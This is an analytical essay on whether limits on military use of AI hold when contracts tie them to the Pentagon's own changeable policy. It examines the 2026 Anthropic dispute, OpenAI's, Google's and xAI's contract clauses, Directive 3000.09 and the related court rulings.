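# How durable are AI safeguards that depend on the customer's own changeable policy? The case of military AI contracts

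## How limits on military AI came to rest on the Pentagon's own rules

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence from commercial companies, and the contracts sometimes limit how the buyer may use it. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its vendors include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Because these systems are general-purpose, a model that drafts maintenance schedules can also sift surveillance data or suggest targets, so the vendor cannot control how the customer uses it simply by choosing what to sell.

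Some contracts prohibit a use outright, while others prohibit it only where the law or the customer's own policy already does. If a limit depends on the customer's policy, the customer can change the limit by rewriting that policy. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over this issue in early 2026. OpenAI then signed an agreement whose limit on autonomous weapons depends on the Pentagon's own rules.

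### The ladder of rules

Several layers of rules bind the US military. The Constitution overrides the rest, and the Pentagon's own rules must comply with statutes and the President's orders. Treaties and statutes rank equally in US courts, so Congress can override an earlier treaty with a later statute, although the country still owes the treaty's other parties what it promised them. The lower layers include doctrine, which is the armed forces' agreed guidance on how to fight, and rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when and against whom troops may use force.

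| Rule | Who can change it | Must the change be public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | In the usual route, two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Yes |
| Treaty | The parties, by agreement. The President needs two-thirds of the Senate to join one, but presidents have withdrawn from several without a vote | In practice yes, since the other parties have to hear of it |
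| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Yes |
| Executive order | The President | Yes |
| Presidential memorandum | The President | Only if the President finds that it has general applicability and legal effect |
| Department directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | No |
| Doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for joint doctrine, each service for its own | No, though much of it is public |
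| Rules of engagement | The Secretary for the standing rules, with commanders adding to them for an operation | No, and most are secret |

For a vendor, the most important distinction is between statutes, which take an act of Congress to change, and the rules below them, which the President and the President's appointees can change alone. Presidential directives stay in force from one administration to the next, but a new President often revokes or amends some of them early on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). If a directive rests on power that Congress delegated, Congress can repeal it, refuse to fund it or write its substance into law. If the President relies on the office's own constitutional powers, as a commander in chief may well do, Congress may have no authority to undo the directive by legislation.

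Lower-level rules also tend to be less public. Executive orders must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* describes the difference between orders and memoranda as more one of form than substance, so a President who prefers not to publish an order can often issue a memorandum instead. Many national security directives are secret, and some stay secret for decades after the administration that issued them leaves office.

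The Pentagon's directives rank below the law, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets the rules for writing and changing them. The office in charge of a directive reviews it every year and checks that it agrees with the law and with "the policies of the current administration". Other parts of the department comment on a proposed change and may formally object, but the drafting office can proceed over an objection if it explains the disagreement to the official who signs. If the Pentagon's lawyers find a text legally insufficient, however, the office has to rework it.

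The rulebook allows 160 workdays for a new or reissued directive, about seven and a half months, not counting the first drafting. It allows 98 workdays for a substantive change to less than a quarter of the text and 51 for a cancellation, so under these limits the Pentagon can cancel a safeguard about three times as fast as it can replace one. Senior officials can also order a quicker timetable, and the Secretary can bypass the process altogether by setting department policy in a "Secretarial policy memorandum". Even unclassified memoranda go on a website that only holders of a government access card can open, and releasing one to the public requires separate approval.

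The procedures for changing a rule of this kind offer some protection against a careless change by a mid-level office, but very little against a Secretary who wants to remove it.

### Weapons, and software that only recommends

The Pentagon policy at the centre of the dispute is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and could override it.

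A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may handle other tasks, such as tracking and identifying objects and timing the shot. A familiar example is a homing missile that someone fires at a particular aircraft. A group of targets must be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a general category, such as every tank of a given model.

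Language models have so far appeared in decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but do not themselves release weapons. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), by the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman, cites Washington Post reporting that Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran through the Maven Smart System of the data-analysis contractor Palantir. The Pentagon is not publicly known to be running Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A contract term about autonomous weapons may therefore not cover the military use that people are arguing about.

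The directive's central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to control the weapon by hand or approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

### The dispute of early 2026

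Anthropic's limits were in place before the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic had dropped some of its civilian restrictions for these customers but kept terms that would have ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those terms were in place and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won contracts worth up to $200 million each that month.

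The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, apart from its two exceptions.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made that bargaining position policy. In an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) interpreted the contract language to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one.

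While Hegseth was removing the vendors' limits, he also opened the Pentagon's own to revision, in passages of the memo that the public debate mostly overlooked. He directed the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Pentagon directive is policy, not law, so "any lawful use" does not by itself give a vendor the right to hold the Pentagon to one.

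The Pentagon argued that it should decide how the military uses AI, and Hegseth objected to a company holding any "veto power" over the military. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic's stance could jeopardise critical operations. Commanders also have reason to fear a tool that its maker could withdraw during an operation. After reports that US forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic reportedly asked about that use, and some officials concluded that it might try to restrict other uses.

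On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for foreign adversaries who might sabotage government systems. The government had never applied it to an American company. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

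Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each exception. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. On surveillance he objected to the law itself, because it lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If so, a promise to stay within the law would still allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

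At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received formal letters on 4 March and challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March.

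OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists red lines that include both of Anthropic's, and argues that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use. But the published weapons clause bars the system from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After a public backlash, the two sides agreed on stronger surveillance language on 2 March, though the published additions did not change the weapons clause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", in a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop*.

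The two companies claimed much the same limits but differed on who should define and enforce them. Anthropic wanted the contract itself to state the prohibitions, and it wanted the power to enforce them. OpenAI accepted limits defined by outside authorities, which in Tillipman's reading leaves the government to interpret them. OpenAI disputes that this makes its limits weak. It says that the contract holds the Pentagon to current policies even if those policies later change, and that OpenAI keeps technical controls of its own. These two claims need to be tested separately.

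### How a borrowed policy stops protecting

The most direct way to change a policy is to revise its text. This is a real possibility for the autonomy directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting it, Xiaodon Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

A waiver lets an official set aside a rule in a particular case without changing its text. The directive requires top Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

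Officials reinterpret a policy when they keep its wording but change what they take it to mean or permit. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves plenty of room for this. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

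A policy can go unenforced without anyone deciding to change it or disagreeing about what it means. Someone breaches it, and nobody with the power to intervene does so. A vendor is badly placed to help, because its remedies under a government contract generally come after the breach, if it learns of the breach at all.

These four failures leave very different evidence. A vendor can compare a revised directive with the old one if the Pentagon releases it. A reinterpretation may exist only in a legal memo or in a commander's habits. An exemption excludes a class of systems from the policy from the start, as the autonomy directive does with cyber capabilities, so a contract limit based on the policy never covered those systems.

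Safeguards can be compared by who can change the rule, how fast they can do it, who must be told, and who can stop a use that goes ahead anyway. The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can sign a new version of the autonomy directive. This ordinarily takes months, but either of them can shorten the timetable. By statute, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and must also notify Congress of waivers, but has no such duty to vendors. As for stopping a use, every official the directive empowers to approve or refuse a weapon works inside the Pentagon.

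## Fixed bans, dynamic references and static references in contracts

A contract can limit a customer's use of AI directly or by referring to an outside rule. A fixed ban names the forbidden use in the contract itself. A dynamic reference applies an outside rule, such as a statute or a department policy, as it stands on the day the AI is used. A static reference applies the rule as it stood on a stated date. If the Pentagon later rewrites the rule, only the limit set by a dynamic reference changes.

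Anthropic's two exceptions were fixed prohibitions. Its usage policy for military customers "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither phrase depends on what a directive requires. But someone still has to decide what they cover. In his February statement, Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The autonomy directive's definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises, so a drone with a human supervisor might fall outside Anthropic's ban even though the Pentagon would class it as an autonomous weapon.

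Even a fixed prohibition only stops the customer from changing the terms alone. The two sides can amend it together, and a vendor can stop asking for it. OpenAI's public terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In February 2025, Google removed its pledge against weapons and surveillance work.

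The power to grant exceptions also moves to the vendor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Michael described this as Anthropic wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond the usage policy itself.

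### OpenAI's clauses, sentence by sentence

OpenAI's contract sets its limits mostly by reference to other rules. OpenAI has published two paragraphs of the February text, one on general use and weapons and one on intelligence, and the March surveillance language. The opening sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the sentence names no protocols, so these two conditions add little to the legal limits.

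The next sentence, on weapons, bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The sentence contains no date. Its second half covers other high-stakes decisions, but only those for which "the same authorities" require a human decision-maker's approval.

OpenAI's public red line, by contrast, is a fixed, unconditional ban on any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. An OpenAI spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept in September 2026 that the signed agreement reflects the company's restrictions. However, the contract sentence that corresponds to the red line refers to rules set by others.

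The testing sentence is the only place in the two paragraphs where a date identifies a particular version of a Pentagon policy. It cites "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" and requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. But it fixes only a duty to test, which implies that the Pentagon may deploy such systems once they pass. The contract also restates that duty in its own words, so the duty would arguably survive a rewriting of the directive even without the date.

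The intelligence paragraph requires any handling of private information to comply with several authorities:

- the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches
- the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA)
- Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work
- "applicable DoD directives" that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

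The years in this list are part of the statutes' names. Reading "1978" as freezing FISA in its original form would be odd, because Congress has amended the act many times and added one of its most important surveillance powers, Section 702, in 2008. The executive branch can rewrite the last two items on the list without Congress.

The rest of the paragraph has the same structure. It bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which seems to allow monitoring that the authorities constrain in some way. It also bars domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act (an 1878 statute that restricts the use of the military as police) and "other applicable law" permit.

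### Whether the contract freezes today's rules

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", which would make every reference static. The published wording supports this for the testing sentence, but support is hard to find elsewhere.

A court would begin with the contract's wording. The phrase "as in effect on 27 February 2026" makes a reference static, and "as amended from time to time" makes it dynamic. If the contract has neither, the court has to look for other signs of what the parties meant.

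One sign of whether a reference is static or dynamic is how specific it is. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the US Supreme Court described a traditional rule for reading statutes. Under that rule, a statute that cites another by title or section number adopts it as it stood when the citing statute was enacted, while a statute that refers to a general body of law adopts that law as it stands whenever a question comes up. Similar reasoning applies to contracts. "Law, regulation, or Department policy" is about as general as a reference can be, while a reference to a directive by number and date is very specific.

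Another sign is how the same contract handles similar matters elsewhere. *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) concerned offshore oil leases that mentioned certain future regulations and then added a catch-all for "all other applicable" statutes and regulations. The Supreme Court held that the catch-all covered only existing rules, because the leases named future rules where the parties wanted to include them. OpenAI could cite the case to show that an undated reference can be static. But in its own contract, the parties dated a directive in the testing sentence and put no date in the weapons sentence immediately before it. That contrast and the present tense of "requires" suggest a test that someone applies at the time of each use.

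According to the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, almost all the legal opinions at the time rejected OpenAI's reading that the language locked in current law. He saw a case that the sentence citing the directive locked in its current version, but thought the directive "little practical barrier" either way. Tillipman is more cautious, and notes that the public cannot assess how any freeze works without the full agreement.

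She is right that a definitions clause elsewhere in the contract could make every reference in it static. But OpenAI introduced its excerpt as "the relevant language", and it would probably have included such a clause, which would have been the best answer to its critics. Based on the public text, the weapons limit is more naturally read as dynamic.

Foreign investors have long asked governments for a stronger protection, the stabilisation clause. In it, a host state promises an oil or mining company that later changes in its law will not apply to the project, or that it will compensate the company for the cost of those changes. Libya had agreed that the petroleum rules in force on a certain date would govern some American oil concessions, and that later amendments would not affect the companies' rights without their consent. Libya nationalised the concessions anyway, and the arbitrator in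 *Texaco v. Libya* (1977) held that it had broken its contracts.

Five years later, the tribunal in *Kuwait v. Aminoil* read a stabilisation clause more narrowly. The majority held that it did not prevent Kuwait from nationalising a concession, because a state would have to give up that power expressly. Even a clause written to freeze the law may therefore not cover the change the investor feared most.

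The comparison with AI contracts has limits. An investor wants to protect its profits, so compensation can make up for most of the harm, but damages cannot undo a strike for a vendor that wants to keep its model out of autonomous weapons. A static reference in a vendor's contract would keep the old policy as the standard for that vendor's product, but the Pentagon could still change its policy for everyone else.

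### When policy "requires human control"

The weapons sentence has a more basic problem, which would remain even if the contract froze every rule it mentions. The sentence applies only where some rule "requires human control", but the autonomy directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is disputed whether requiring human judgment amounts to requiring human control, and the answer determines whether the sentence restricts autonomous weapons at all.

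The Pentagon could argue that judgment and control differ. On this view, a commander exercises judgment by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, and nobody has to control it once it is on its way. American diplomats have long preferred "human judgment" to "meaningful human control", the phrase that many other governments and campaigners have favoured in international talks on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon is right, the directive never "requires human control" in the contract's sense, so it never triggers the ban.

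OpenAI could reply that courts try to give every contract term some effect. The parties cited the directive in the next sentence, so they probably had it in mind when they wrote of human control. This argument is reasonable but may not achieve much. If "human control" means whatever level of human judgment is "appropriate", the contract bars only what the directive already bars, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

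Some policies do clearly require human involvement. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for example, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a policy would be much better suited to triggering the ban, but it would not determine whether the ban applies to an armed drone.

The term "autonomous weapons" is also open to dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that it has no agreed meaning. The contract's word "independently" is open to dispute too, because the Pentagon might say that a model does not direct a weapon independently if an officer set the mission.

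### One drone under four contract terms

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a road for two hours and destroy enemy military vehicles. An AI model picks each vehicle and strikes it, and nobody approves or watches the individual strikes. The strikes comply with the law of war, and the drone has passed the Pentagon's senior review. The Secretary of Defense then signs a new directive that drops the human judgment standard. This particular change is hypothetical, but Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reported that the June presidential memorandum orders a sweeping revision of the existing guardrails.

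| Contract term | Before the new directive | After the new directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prohibition: no fully autonomous weapons | Barred | Barred |
| Dynamic reference: barred where policy requires human control | Disputed: barred only if "human judgment" counts as "human control" | Allowed |
| Static reference: barred where policy required human control on 25 January 2023 | Disputed, for the same reason | Still disputed, with the same answer as before |
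| Any lawful use | Allowed | Allowed |

The static reference preserves whatever the old policy allowed or prohibited. If the Pentagon is right about human control, the contract allowed the drone from the start, and freezing the policy preserves that permission. OpenAI's claim about current policies would matter for this drone only if OpenAI first won the argument about the trigger.

The fixed prohibition gives the clearest result, partly because of how the example is set up. If an operator watched the strikes on a screen and could call them off, Amodei's definition might no longer cover the drone.

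Unlike a static reference, a dynamic one also picks up improvements in the policy. If a later Secretary required a person to approve every strike, OpenAI's weapons limit would tighten without renegotiation. A vendor could get both benefits by tying the limit to the policy at signing or at the time of use, whichever is stricter. This would not solve the problem of the trigger, which the vendor could avoid by stating in the contract what a human has to do.

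### The March amendments

The language that OpenAI announced on 2 March bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. It includes the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Axios noted that the earlier text covered only "private information", which would have left out location and browsing records bought from data brokers. The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

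The addition is closer to a fixed prohibition than anything in the February paragraphs, since it describes the forbidden conduct directly. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, thought the limit on commercial data went beyond current law. But the addition opens with a reference to "applicable laws", and Tillipman finds it unclear whether those words limit the ban or merely reinforce it. She concludes that they make the ban depend on authorities the Pentagon interprets, because the rest of the agreement leaves interpretation to the government.

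The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may matter even more. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, explains that agencies buying data in bulk under Executive Order 12333 generally treat Americans' records as incidental. He cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were American, the military obtained sensitive data on nearly a million Americans and could argue that it had not done so intentionally.

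Laperruque also points out that the government has long treated "surveillance" as the collection of data, not searches of data it already holds. Carson showed how a determined Pentagon lawyer could use this to argue that asking a model which people in Tulsa went to a mosque and then booked a trip to New York is not surveillance, because the government had already acquired the data. The lawyer could also argue that it is not "tracking" or "monitoring", because a single search does not follow anyone over time. Carson was not predicting that the Pentagon would take this position, but the contract's wording leaves room for it, so even language close to a fixed prohibition needs definitions.

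The amendment also covered who may use the system. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction but asks whether those agencies could get other parts of the Pentagon to run tasks for them.

### What other vendors accepted

Less is public about xAI's agreement. The company, which makes the Grok models, accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI is not publicly known to have obtained any exception for weapons or surveillance.

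Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* quotes contract language under which the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance. The same words apply to autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

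On its face, Google's weapons language is a fixed term, because it does not refer to Pentagon policy. It also names target selection, so it could cover decision-support systems, which OpenAI's sentence on directing weapons does not clearly cover. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not" or "will not", and The Next Web reads it as advice rather than a prohibition. The contract does not define "appropriate", and it denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A term that does not depend on the customer's policy can therefore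 still restrict the customer very little.

The Pentagon had offered Anthropic a similar clause. According to thezvi, citing Michael, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered "as appropriate" a loophole. On 26 February, Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the company's two limits (Fortune, 2026).

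The sides may have been closer than their public statements suggested. Thezvi, relying partly on private sources, says the Pentagon was willing in the last days to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on being able to analyse bulk data about Americans. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

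Outsiders cannot check much of this against the contracts. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, although it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

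Even the final text was hard to identify. One of the released OpenAI documents called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed it was the signed version and later said it was not, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not include it.

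### The case for deferring to the customer

The Pentagon's argument for "any lawful use" starts from democratic authority, since voters choose the President, who commands the armed forces, but not the heads of AI companies. An appeals court refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, responded that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei had already conceded this point.

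But this premise does not show that a contract should defer to "Department policy". Voters also elect Congress, which has no vote on the autonomy directive. The executive would often be judging the legality of its own conduct, too. Laperruque notes that the executive has never publicly explained how its purchases of commercial data comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on those purchases. He also recalls the Justice Department memos of 2001 that claimed legal authority for dragnet surveillance and torture. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the government withdrew them as unsound.

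Some people at the AI companies do not want their employers to decide either. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, supported the March amendments but wrote that the world's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies" (quoted in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*). He wanted democratic processes to settle the open questions before intelligence agencies got access.

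The next premise, Hegseth's "veto power" objection, is that a vendor that bars a lawful use takes part of a military decision for itself. The reply is that a vendor's refusal is not a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them.

Switching was not easy, however, because until the xAI deal Claude was the only model on the systems that handle the military's most sensitive work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was close to completing the move. Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have put the Pentagon through months of transition, which could matter a great deal in wartime but falls short of a veto. The objection would be stronger if every capable vendor insisted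 on the same ban.

The argument also relies on commanders' need for dependable tools. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, contends that the vendor of a critical system creates operational uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to object to exceptions that depend on a phone call during an operation, but a weaker reason to object to a ban that both sides know about before they sign, since commanders can plan around it. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was also partly about dependability.

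The final premise is that the law already prevents serious abuses, and that Congress can act if it does not. Amodei's objection to current surveillance law is a reply to the first claim. On the second, Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing guardrails for military AI. The premises make a fairly strong case for Congress to set the limits, but a much weaker one for letting the Pentagon set them by policy in the meantime. There is a democratic objection to static references too, since they tie a new administration to its predecessor's policy, but it has limited force when the agreement lasts two years.

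Courts have disagreed on how far the Pentagon may go against a vendor that refuses to defer to it. On 27 August the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute.

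The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech. But it held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's successor would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

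Seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, have urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. While the ruling stands, a vendor that insists on a fixed prohibition risks losing its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, a risk it could avoid by accepting a dynamic reference.

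## What the autonomy directive requires and how it has been rewritten

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on what Pentagon policy requires, and the main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons is the autonomy directive. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the original in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a longer version in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it again within 90 days.

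### What the 2023 text requires

Most of the Department of Defense's 2023 text consists of instructions to the officials who design, test, buy and approve weapons. The human judgment standard is itself a design rule that requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgment. The people who use the weapons have a separate, more general duty to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

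Testers must examine the hardware and software under realistic conditions and look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when a complex system is running. If a weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Testing continues after the weapon enters service, because a software change can break a safety feature.

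The tests, together with training and doctrine, have to give the Pentagon "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. The weapon should work as expected against an enemy who adapts, fail rarely, and do limited harm when it fails. It should also complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it has to break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

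In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the directive, Paul Scharre (2023) takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, so his reading carries some weight. But the directive sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. A drone that patrols one road for two hours and a drone that hunts across a province for a week could both meet this requirement, as long as the commander intended it. The directive also tolerates some failures, since its glossary defines minimising them as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

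Autonomous weapons outside a list of exempt classes also need senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

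At the development stage, the reviewers look mainly at designs and plans, including how the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the fielding stage, they need results, including a completed full legal review and tests showing that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The 2023 directive set up an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the reviewers. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. They must be government employees or serving military personnel. The group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review but does not approve weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the rewrite, said the group's job was to "put the paper package together" for senior leaders, according to Breaking Defense's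 *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

AI in these weapons must also follow the Pentagon's five AI ethics principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be governable, for instance, a system must let people disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

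The directive reproduces these principles in full. It also requires weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, a separate document that officials can rewrite without changing the directive. The requirement doesn't cite a dated version of the strategy, so even a contract tied to the directive's current text might allow this requirement to change with the strategy.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

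The Department of Defense's 2012 text had the same structure, with the human judgment standard at the top and senior review for weapons that went beyond certain familiar uses. Many of the differences are in the details.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | Designs must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Same standard |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons perform as required | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
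| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other operational constraints |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing its own targets | No equivalent rule |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular group, such as one tank formation, and not a general class |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule on a new senior review | New review if the algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially |
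| AI | No direct reference | Ethics principles and AI testing |

Several of the additions tightened the policy, including the limit on area and the definition of a target group, which narrowed what developers could call semi-autonomous. Scharre considers the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". Without it, a developer could win approval for one weapon and then use software updates to turn it into a quite different one.

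The 2023 version also requires officials to document their reasons when they decide that a weapon does not need senior review. Under the old directive, Scharre writes, nobody in the ordinary buying process had to ask whether a weapon needed that review.

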